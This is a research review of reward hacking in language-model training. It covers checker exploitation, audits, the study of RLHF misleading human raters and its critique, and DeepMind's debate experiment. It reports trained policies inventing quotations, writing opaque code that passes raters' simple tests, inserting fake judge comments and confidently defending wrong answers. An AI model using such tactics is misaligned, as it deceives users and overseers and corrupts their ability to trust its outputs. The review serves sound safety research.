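Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected errors also tend to favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, a policy might learn the format the checker expects, which helps correct answers but helps accepted errors even more. The term is negative when learning to pass the checker mainly involves learning the real method.

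The second term, hack bias, is q multiplied by the squared distance between the gradients for accepted errors and correct answers, so it can't be negative. As accepted errors make up more of the approved answers, they contribute more to each update. Their growth can therefore reinforce itself, and only sufficiently negative leakage can stop that growth.

In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the first term starts at −1 and the second at 4q, so the share of accepted errors grows from the outset if it starts above 25%. When that share started at 10%, approval and correctness rose together. When it started at 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% correctness fell throughout.

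A policy can become more accurate even while q, the share of approved answers that are wrong, rises. Suppose a checker approves 50 of 100 answers, and 40 of those 50 are correct. If it later approves 80, of which 56 are correct, q has risen from 20% to 30%, but the policy is more accurate. If it then approves 90, of which only 45 are correct, accuracy has fallen even though approval has risen again. Accuracy falls when the rise in q removes more correct answers than the rise in approvals adds.

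Moya and colleagues also work through a softmax policy with one answer of each kind. The accepted error gains on the correct answer whenever it starts out more common. Both earn the same reward, so unlike in the three-way example, the trend does not later reverse in favour of the correct answer.

#### An experiment with a large truth advantage

To test the theory, Moya and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace six digits according to a set of rules, producing a twelve-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could win approval by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject.

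In the main version, 30.5% of the model's answers to test prompts were correct at the start, and another 39.1% were wrong but approved by the checker. The checker approved every correct answer and about 56% of wrong ones, a truth advantage of 44 points. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the approval rate had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, and the share of correct answers had fallen to 2.2%. Approval rose and correctness fell in all five repeats.

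This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' result that any positive truth advantage eliminates errors, because they give every wrong answer the same chance of approval. In this experiment, the truth advantage came entirely from the errors that the checker rejected, and correct answers had no advantage over copied hints. Once the rejected errors had almost disappeared, so had the truth advantage. The experiment made exploitation easy, since the prompt supplied the shortcut and the fine-tuning taught the model to use it. But it shows that correctness can collapse even when it starts with a large advantage and the policy already gives many correct answers.

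### Why the reward record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record is not enough by itself for a developer to find the problem, even if it includes every parameter and gradient along with the prompts, answers and verdicts. Their argument compares two possible answer keys, one in which every approved answer is correct and another in which some approved answers are wrong. Training uses neither key, so with the same random choices it produces the same answers, verdicts and updates in both cases. A monitor that relies only on this record therefore cannot determine which key is right.

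A developer who knows that some approved answers are wrong still has to find out which ones. For any set of approved answers, one answer key might label half of them correct and the other half wrong, while another key reverses the labels. A change to training that makes the wrong answers rarer under the first key makes the correct answers rarer under the second. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method using only the reward record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

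The same limit applies to a common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The penalty restricts how far the policy moves, whether towards the truth or towards errors that raters accept. If the policy has become more accurate than it was at the start, the penalty can pull it back towards its old mistakes.

The proof shows that no monitor is guaranteed to work, but some may still work well in practice. A developer who knows something about the task can dismiss many answer keys as impossible. In the digit experiment, for example, anyone who knew the rules could see at once that the copied hints were wrong. Monitoring is hardest on questions where nobody involved in training has that knowledge.

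### How audits change the incentive

In Moya and colleagues' scheme, an audit reveals whether an approved answer is correct. Training can then apply a simple correction, adjusting the parameters to make the errors that auditors find less likely. But since all answers share the same parameters, this may also suppress correct ones.

Moya and colleagues therefore propose projected audit correction, which removes the part of the correction that would change the overall approval rate, at least over a small step. Approval then rises as fast as it would have without the correction, and any reduction in accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in correct answers. The correction must still be strong enough to outweigh the reward for accepted errors.

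In the digit experiment, this raised correctness on test prompts from 30.5% to 97.2% when every approved answer was audited. When each approved answer had a one-in-four chance of being audited, correctness still reached 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of about 293. The simpler correction did just as well by the end, reaching 98.4% with full auditing, but it improved more slowly. After five rounds, its correctness on a separate set of prompts was 66%, compared with 85% for the projected version.

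The auditors made no mistakes and could have selected any approved answer. The guarantee would no longer hold if they never checked a certain kind of answer or made the same mistakes as the raters. For questions that are hard to verify, an expert might need hours to audit a single answer. Even so, the results suggest that a developer may not need to audit most answers, as long as the audits are reliable and cover the errors that training is reinforcing.

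The guarantee also depends on the checker approving every correct answer. Human raters reject some correct answers, and a policy can increase its approval by giving fewer of those answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are correct, and raters approve 40 of the correct answers and 20 errors. Later, they approve 45 correct answers and 15 errors, but the policy gives only five correct answers that they reject, down from 20. Approval is still 60% and accepted errors have fallen, but correct answers have dropped from 60 to 50. To detect this, auditors would have to check rejected answers as well.

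## Did feedback training make wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate?

The experiments in the previous section used automatic checkers and AI judges in place of people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after its feedback training, then compared their verdicts with an answer key. The raters approved more of the trained model's answers and accepted far more of the wrong ones, but the model was hardly any more accurate.

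In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later reviewed the code and found that, in one of the two tasks, the model had rarely seen enough text to work out the right answer. This changes what the original numbers are evidence for, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Two tasks with an answer key

One task, reading comprehension, used questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question is about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four possible answers: the right one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to pick one and argue for it, so guessing would be right about half the time.

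The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS dataset. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

Both policies had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The reading policy began as Meta's Llama 2 and first learned to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. The programming policy began as DeepSeek-Coder and learned to imitate about 2,100 reference solutions. PPO then trained each of these starting policies to get more reward.

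### Three substitutes for human approval

During training, Wen and colleagues used three rewards that imitate human approval. For the reading task, they trained two reward models. The task-specific one learned to predict whether a person would accept an answer and its argument from verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected for a debate experiment. The general one learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers.

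For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked programs mostly by running simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests, meaning the two that the starting policy's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness was a weaker predictor of the verdicts, with a correlation of 0.49.

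### How people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, they hired 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork. These raters had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

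The researchers had screened both groups in a practice round. They dropped those of the 45 initial readers who did badly, especially anyone who blindly agreed with the model, and those of the 20 initial programmers who cheated or were careless.

Raters earned more for correct verdicts. They used a five-step scale to state their confidence that an answer was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rater did not approve. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and no one judged the same question twice.

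### Where the extra approval came from

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easy tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate is the share of all verdicts that disagreed with the answer key. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases.

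Comparing the changes in approval and in raters' error rate shows whether right or wrong answers gained approval. Accepting a wrong answer that raters would previously have rejected raises both approval and the error rate, while accepting another right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so if accuracy stayed the same, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs.

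By the same arithmetic, wrong answers account for about 8.4 of the 9.4 points that the general reward added. Under the task-specific reward, wrong answers added about 10.8 points and right answers subtracted 4.8, so raters apparently rejected more right answers than before. Wen and colleagues do not report this breakdown, but it follows from their figures. A two-point change in accuracy would shift each part by only one point.

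The raters made more errors after the model was trained, even though they worked at least as hard. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On programs from the trained policy, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds on average instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. A few gullible people did not produce the result, since the error rate rose for 71% of raters under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general reward and 90% in programming. Wen and colleagues tested whether the average rise could be due to chance and got p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming result, which is based on only ten raters, is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

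#### Which wrong answers the false positive rate covers

The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Using the same questions makes the comparison fairer, but the rates may not apply to all wrong answers. Each rate also rests on about 100 questions. Wen and colleagues picked 200 questions that the policy got right both times or wrong both times, half of each, and another 50 that it got right only once. A rise of 18 to 24 points is still unlikely to be chance with a sample of this size.

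Approval and the error rate depend on all 250 questions, which the researchers reweighted to restore the true proportions. If only one of the two policies was right on half of the dataset's questions, each of the 50 questions would count four times as much as each of the other 200. The estimates could therefore be noisier than expected from a sample of 250.

### What the convincing errors looked like

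One reading question was about what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Both policies chose the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money. The starting policy's argument was general, that publishers would save on some costs and attract more authors. The trained policy's argument included what looked like quotations from the article, with named researchers and a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. A rater agreed with it and gave the statistics as a reason.

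Wen and colleagues found that both policies tended to invent evidence. The starting policy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained policy's were more believable. The trained policy was also better at picking real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its arguments were more consistent. In one case, the starting policy defended one answer for most of its argument, then switched to the other, which a rater noticed. The trained policy defended the same wrong answer throughout, and the rater accepted it.

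In programming, wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first. For one problem, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and had a short, clearly named function in which a rater could easily find the mistake. The trained policy's program had nested loops and no such function, and it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The rater accepted it because it passed every test the rater wrote.

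After training, wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow, so raters depended more on tests and less on reading the code. These programs contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Some of this is real improvement, since a program that handles simple inputs and doesn't crash is better than one that fails immediately. But raters used these signs to decide whether the whole program was correct.

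After training, raters who accepted a wrong answer on the reading task also had 100% confidence in it more often. On programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because raters knew the problems were difficult and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### How much truth advantage was left?

Wen and colleagues do not report the acceptance rate of correct answers, but the raters' error rate gives an estimate of the truth advantage. A rater makes a mistake by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. If half of the answers are right, and t and f are the acceptance rates of true and false answers as before, then:

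error rate = ½(1 − t) + ½f, so t − f = 1 − 2 × error rate

The reading policy was close to this point. Chandna and colleagues put its accuracy at about 52% before training with the general reward and 50% after. For programming, they measured the starting policy's accuracy at about 35%. If training did not change that accuracy, the same reasoning gives a rougher estimate for programming, which also depends on the false positive rate from the smaller set of questions.

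| Training reward | Truth advantage before | Truth advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| General (reading) | about 18 points | about 4 points |
| Task-specific (reading) | about 14 points | about −17 points |
| Two easy tests (programming) | about 36 points | about 10 to 14 points |

The negative figure would mean that raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones and did worse than chance. The figure is uncertain, because any chance error in the raters' error rate is doubled in the truth advantage. The decline is better supported than the exact level, since it appears under all three rewards and is consistent with the rise in false positives.

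By the break-even rule, the reading policy could already gain more approval before training by becoming more persuasive than by becoming more accurate, since about half of its answers were wrong and the truth advantage was only 18 points. Ten more points of accuracy would have added 1.8 points of approval before training and only 0.4 after training with the general reward.

However, these estimates describe hurried people, and the policy was trained on rewards that only imitated them, so what it learned depended on the truth advantage under those rewards. In programming, that advantage was certainly positive, because every correct program passes the two easy tests and many wrong ones do not. In the reading task, the reward models had much less information than the raters did.

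### Training on the answer key

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness, rewarding a reading answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed all the official tests. Raters then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the imitation rewards. On the reading task, training did not reward the policy for improving its arguments. Raters often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted against approval. On programs, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

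Ten more points of accuracy could raise the reading policy's approval by 1.8 points, so a slight loss of persuasiveness would be enough to explain why its approval stayed flat. A developer who looked only at approval would probably have preferred the policy that became more convincing to the one that became more accurate.

This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of reward made wrong answers more convincing. If PPO alone had done this, training on the answer key should have done it to a similar extent. Wen and colleagues also take the rise in accuracy as a sign that their training code worked.

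### What the reading policy could not see

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI models. They reran the reading task with the general reward and got the same pattern as before, with rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But they noticed that their trained policies chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B for 88.5% of questions, which they had not known.

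A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens at once, so some cutting was unavoidable, but that limit is more than eight times the one set in the code.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions of each passage and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question unambiguously. GPT-4o classified the shortened passage as insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It isn't a perfect judge of this, but with the full passage it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly.

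During the policy's training, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's answer with its argument, but not the passage, so neither could check whether a quotation was invented. The task-specific reward model had also learned without the passages, so it could only pick up features of an argument that tended to go with human approval.

Chandna and colleagues think that on most questions the policy could learn to sound right but not to be right. That also fits the invented evidence. A policy without the relevant part of a story in its input has nothing real to quote from it, and a reward model without the story in its input cannot detect that a quote is invented.

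#### Was any accuracy within reach?

A policy that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time (13.6% plus half of 86.4%). The starting policy was right about 52% of the time, so the shortened passages left only a little room to improve. The true ceiling may have been somewhat higher, because GPT-4o applied a strict standard and a shortened passage might hint at an answer without settling it. Wrong answers in a reading test can also have a recognisable style, which could help the policy guess.

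The policy trained on the answer key did become more accurate, but Wen and colleagues do not say whether it read the same shortened passages. If it did, some improvement in accuracy was possible, and the claim that persuasion was the policy's only option is slightly too strong. Still, a small gain from hints is very different from learning to read the story. The result does not show whether a policy with the whole text would have learned to persuade rather than to answer correctly.

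#### Shortened problems in programming

Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in programming. The code limited problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens each, which truncated about 30% to 35% of the descriptions. They suggest that the limit on program length might have rewarded dense programs, which are harder for people to read. A policy given only part of a description might also have added complicated code to cover cases that the missing part might have specified.

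They add that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, and that seems right. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete. A length limit could help explain why the programs were hard to read, but not why they passed the raters' simple tests. The reward consisted of two simple tests, which explains that well enough.

### A run with the full story

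Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment, again with the general reward, but with several changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, so they replaced Llama 2 with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts. They asked the policy to give its reasoning before its answer instead of after. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it would look for evidence and discount any quotation that did not match the story word for word. An automatic check marked which quotations matched.

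In this version, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it went from about 52% to about 50%. The trained policy also chose A and B fairly evenly.

In Chandna and colleagues' training record, accuracy rose from 36% to 70%, but part of the rise came from learning to finish in time rather than from reading better. Early in training, the policy sometimes used up its word limit on reasoning and never reached an answer, and its starting accuracy was well below what guessing would achieve. Finishing every answer would bring a guessing policy only to about 50%, so most of the remaining 20 points or so must reflect better answers.

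#### What the ablation separates

With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell which one mattered, so Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, a repeat of the experiment with one part removed. They kept the new model and the new instructions but shortened the policy's passages again and hid the story from the reward model.

| Version | Model and instructions | Access to the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
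| Original | Old | Policy saw the start, reward model saw nothing | About 52% → 50% |
| Ablation | New | Policy saw the start, reward model saw nothing | Little better than chance |
| Full correction | New | Both saw all of it | 49% → 72% |

The last two rows differ only in access to the story, so the missing text limited accuracy. When the story was available, training on a general reward model made the policy more accurate, even though that reward model had learned from ordinary people's preferences.

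The ablation gives less support to the claim in Chandna and colleagues' summary that the missing text was entirely responsible for reward hacking. They define reward hacking as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy. In the ablation the text was missing again, but accuracy did not fall. By their definition, then, the missing text was not enough to produce reward hacking without the older model or the original instructions. They did not test the changes to the model and the instructions separately, and they argue that the original result is fragile whichever change was responsible.

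The definition's threshold is also odd, because accuracy in the original experiment fell by only about two points and Wen and colleagues' claim did not depend on any fall. They claimed that approval rose without a matching rise in accuracy and that wrong answers became more convincing. In the ablation, the reward apparently rose while accuracy stayed near chance, which is much the same pattern. No one asked people to judge the ablation's wrong answers, so we don't know whether they would have found them more convincing.

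#### What the re-examination did not repeat

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, train with the task-specific reward or repeat the programming training. They had a small academic budget, and each run with the full story took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, since that reward model was not given the story either. They also point out, as the original paper does, that a policy would normally have to fool the reward model before what it learned could fool people.

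The lack of a human study matters most. A policy that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers to 28% of questions, and accuracy alone cannot show whether training made those answers more or less convincing.

The quotation check makes the comparison even harder. Invented quotations were among the original policy's most effective tricks, and the new set-up exposed them. This run therefore does not show how a policy behaves when raters have the text but no such check.

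### How Wen and colleagues replied

Chandna and colleagues printed a reply from Wen and colleagues in full in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. The version for the ICLR conference's blog track leaves it out.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues defend the word "unintended". Their original paper had contrasted its results with experiments in which researchers deliberately create misleading models, for example by instructing a model to deceive or rewarding it for doing so. They say they did neither. They deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate imperfect supervision, but they did not intend the policy to deceive people. In their view, using a reward that a policy can exploit does not make the exploitation intentional. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others may draw the line elsewhere.

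They argue that the set-up is realistic because popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and many companies may not be able to afford to train on long texts, although the leading laboratories probably can. They also say that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, as in earlier work on debate.

Wen and colleagues' point about intention is reasonable, since no one rewarded the policy for being wrong and it still became better at defending wrong answers. Their argument that the setup is realistic is weaker. In the debate experiments they cite, judges could not read the whole story but did have help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The raters in their own study had three minutes with the passage. A reward model that receives none of the passage therefore imitates both groups poorly. Truncation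 is common, but that does not make this experiment a good test of whether a policy would give correct answers when it could.

#### Did the paper disclose the missing text?

Chandna and colleagues are not quite fair in saying that the paper never mentions these features of the set-up. A table in Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the inputs of the task-specific reward model as the question, the answer options and the answer with its argument, and the passage is not among them.

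But few readers would have drawn the right conclusion from that table. The table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received the beginning of it, so the list looks like shorthand. The paper does not mention the 482-token limit, and its description of the task suggests that the model has read the passage. The paper also describes its training methods as standard and innocuous.

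A commenter under the forum post makes a similar complaint. The commenter had understood the paper as a study of natural training and says that other papers cite it that way, but the reply describes it as a "model organism", a system that researchers build to exhibit a problem they want to study. The commenter accepts that faulty feedback training can mislead people without anyone intending it. The discussion shows no further answer from Wen and colleagues.

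### What the two tasks are evidence for

The reading result is evidence about a policy that usually cannot determine the correct answer, trained on the approval of a judge that cannot check it. Under those conditions, feedback training made the policy's arguments more convincing but did not make its answers more accurate. This is unsurprising, since the truth advantage under such a reward must have been close to zero. The policy also could not abstain, because the task required it to pick an answer and defend it.

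Such conditions also occur outside the experiment. A chatbot may have access to only part of a long document, or a user may ask about events the chatbot has no record of. If the reward model lacks the same information, it may well score a detailed invention higher than an admission of ignorance. But a developer can often fix this by supplying the missing text, and the corrected run suggests that this can be very effective.

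The re-examination does not affect one part of the reading result. The policy learned to persuade a reward model that could not see the passage, yet its arguments also persuaded people who could. These people had little time, but they were experienced readers, and the researchers paid them to be right. So a policy can learn habits from a weak judge that also work on a better-informed one, which is worrying for anyone who hopes human spot checks will reveal what a reward model has missed.

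The programming result is more relevant to whether a truth advantage is enough. In that experiment, the policy's input usually included the whole problem, and a correct program always earned the reward. Training on all the official tests raised accuracy, so the policy could learn to write better programs. Training on two easy tests barely raised accuracy, and people accepted wrong programs more often. This is probably because a wrong program that passed both tests earned the full reward, which left no incentive to correct it.

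Weak tests did little harm to accuracy in Zhang's experiments. The results may differ from those of Wen and colleagues because of how the researchers chose the tests. Wen and colleagues used the two easiest tests, deliberately letting through as many wrong programs as possible. Differences in the models or the problems could also explain the results. No one has rerun the programming experiment with complete descriptions and a higher limit on length.

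Neither task shows a model that represents the right answer internally but gives raters a different one, which was Cotra's worry. Wen and colleagues tried to identify wrong answers with a probe, a small program that detects patterns in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been nearly perfect at flagging bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On Wen and colleagues' feedback-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal record of which answers were wrong, because training had taught it to produce answers people accept but not to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

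A stronger test would repeat the human study on the policy that had read the full story. That policy was 72% accurate, so 28% of its answers were still wrong. Before training, the original raters approved correct answers 18 points more often than wrong ones. If people judged this policy's answers in the same way, raising the approval rate of its wrong answers by one point would add 0.28 points to overall approval, while raising its accuracy by one point would add only 0.18.

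## What happens over a long training run against a weaker judge?

Wen and colleagues' raters judged answers from only two points, before and after training. Such a comparison can miss it when a model gains accuracy and later loses it, so researchers also need to track approval and correctness throughout a run. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tracked both in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for a policy trained on a smaller AI model's verdicts. The policy's accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising.

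### An earlier rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found a similar curve with reward models. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. They then trained a policy against one of the smaller models. The scores that the smaller model gave the policy's answers kept rising, but the large model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell.

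Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score closely followed this formula, where α and β depend on the smaller reward model:

score = d × (α − β log d)

The formula implies that the score returns to its starting level once the policy has moved about 2.7 times as far as it had at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since a policy with six billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion and exploited the reward model to about the same extent.

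Gao and colleagues also show that if a reward model's mistakes were independent random noise, then under simple assumptions the true score would always rise with the measured one. The fall in the true score therefore suggests another cause, such as mistakes that follow a pattern.

However, they judged quality by another model's opinion, not by correctness or even a person's approval. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did the same in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics so that they could compare approval with known answers.

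### The DeepMind experiment

The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Kenton and colleagues used half for training and half for measurement. The policy was a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The judge got 66.7% of the measurement problems right when it had to solve them itself. The policy started slightly below that score but soon exceeded it.

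In the simplest version, the policy reasoned in private and then wrote a solution for the judge. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of approvals. A program also compared the answers with a key, but training did not use the result. In a second version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided. A third version rewarded the policy for matching the answer key, to show roughly how much accuracy training could achieve.

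| Training reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge's approval, with critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Correct answer | 77.3% | Held steady |

### How the judge lost its grip

Without a critic, the policy learned to write with great authority, take unjustified shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also began to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the policy's steps instead of checking them.

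One problem shows how little mathematics this required. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one by one, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy answered 128, assuming that letter 9 is always still to come and gets typed first. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the other letters have been typed. The policy repeatedly said its logic was sound, and the judge approved the answer.

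To track how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With accuracy p and acceptance rates t and f as before, and a for the overall approval rate:

MCC = (t − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))]

When the judge approves about as many answers as are correct, MCC is close to the truth advantage. MCC declined steadily in the runs without a critic, so the truth advantage had probably begun to shrink while accuracy was still rising.

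Kenton and colleagues do not list the acceptance rates behind these curves, but invented ones show how the incentive could change:

| Stage | Accuracy | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Approval | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 66% | 90% | 40% | 73% | 50 points |
| Peak | 73% | 90% | 63% | 83% | 27 points |
| Late | 68% | 95% | 90% | 93% | 5 points |

At the start, the truth advantage is larger than the 34% error rate, so by the break-even rule a point of accuracy adds more approval than a point of persuasion. At the peak, they add the same amount. Late in training, a point of persuasion adds over six times as much as a point of accuracy. Approval rises throughout, so the change can't be detected from approval alone.

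This explains why accuracy might stop improving, but not why it fell, since a correct answer still earns slightly more in the last row. Perhaps the habits that won approval displaced the careful work that correct answers need. Kenton and colleagues say they don't have a detailed explanation.

### Why correctness might come first

The order suggests that being correct was the easier way to win approval at first, and that exploiting the judge became easier later. The policy had unused ability, since it soon overtook the judge. The judge could also solve most of the problems itself, so ordinary mistakes were hard to get past it. Later, the remaining errors would have been mostly on harder problems, where the policy had less to gain from trying again and the judge was less able to check its answers.

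In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. This is compatible with accuracy rising first, because a trick can be easy to use and still rare at the start of training. The policy already answered most problems correctly, so training had many correct answers to reinforce. As in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, which behavior training reinforces first depends on how often the policy already produces it.

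A policy that has found a trick for convincing the judge can use it on almost any question. Kenton and colleagues trained some policies on only a fifth of the problems. When the reward came from the answer key, these policies improved faster on the training problems, but their gains carried over much less well to new ones. When the reward was the judge's approval, generalisation suffered much less. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics.

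#### A similar run with a much larger gain

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same order in a four-billion-parameter model. The model solved school-level arithmetic problems, then judged its own answers by estimating the probability that each was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with the answer key as the reward. Some of this gain may have come from learning the required answer format. When they kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The model's reasoning had turned into stock claims that the answer was right.

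Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse. The policy found phrases that most of the models approved. Showing the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems helped much more. With 10% of the answers, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. A few reliable checks apparently helped more than several fallible judges, which fits the results of Moya and colleagues' audits.

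#### A case with no initial rise

Approval can rise without accuracy rising first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on similar arithmetic problems, using eight judges. In 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about 4 percentage points, which is within the margin of chance. Under one judge with three billion parameters, the smaller policy's approval on those problems rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

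These policies may have been hard to make more accurate. When Wang rewarded them for correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, while the smaller one gained only 2.2, which is indistinguishable from chance. So the judge was at least partly responsible for the larger policy's lack of progress, but the training might not have taught the smaller one much mathematics under any reward.

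Wang also found that a rise in accuracy during training can overstate what a model has learned. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so it can miss an answer that it would get right if it always chose the likeliest next word. In the four pairings that Wang checked, training mostly made the model less random. In the two main cases, the accuracy of its sampled answers rose by 13 to 23 points, but the answers it gave without randomness hardly changed. Kenton and colleagues' measure of accuracy does not separate reduced randomness from new skill, so part of their policy's early rise could also have come from more consistent use of skills it already had. Greater consistency still helps users, but it is easier to produce than new mathematical skill.

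### What the critic changed

In the debate version, one model learned to play both the solver and the critic. The critic read the solution and wrote a short reply, and then the judge decided whether the solver's answer was correct. If 75% of the verdicts favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

The critic helped the judge stay reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not fall after its peak. In one example, the solver gave a minimum for an expression, and the critic showed in under 100 words that no permitted values could produce it. The judge correctly rejected the answer. The solver still took shortcuts late in training, but it did not develop the same exploits as without a critic.

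The peak was also about 2 points higher, which closes 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the debate version had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats attempts at the same problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem are likely to all fail. The figures come from three runs without a critic, four runs with a critic and one run trained on correct answers.

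They rightly consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. The simpler version's peak of 72.6% would be of little practical use, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training it.

The comparison favours debate in one respect. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This made the solver change more slowly, which could have delayed exploitation even if the critic had contributed nothing. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and tests of earlier solvers against later critics, and of later solvers against earlier critics, suggested that both players had largely stopped improving by then. So the solver had apparently settled into a stable way of playing, and wasn't just going through the same changes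 more slowly.

#### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, its replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed.

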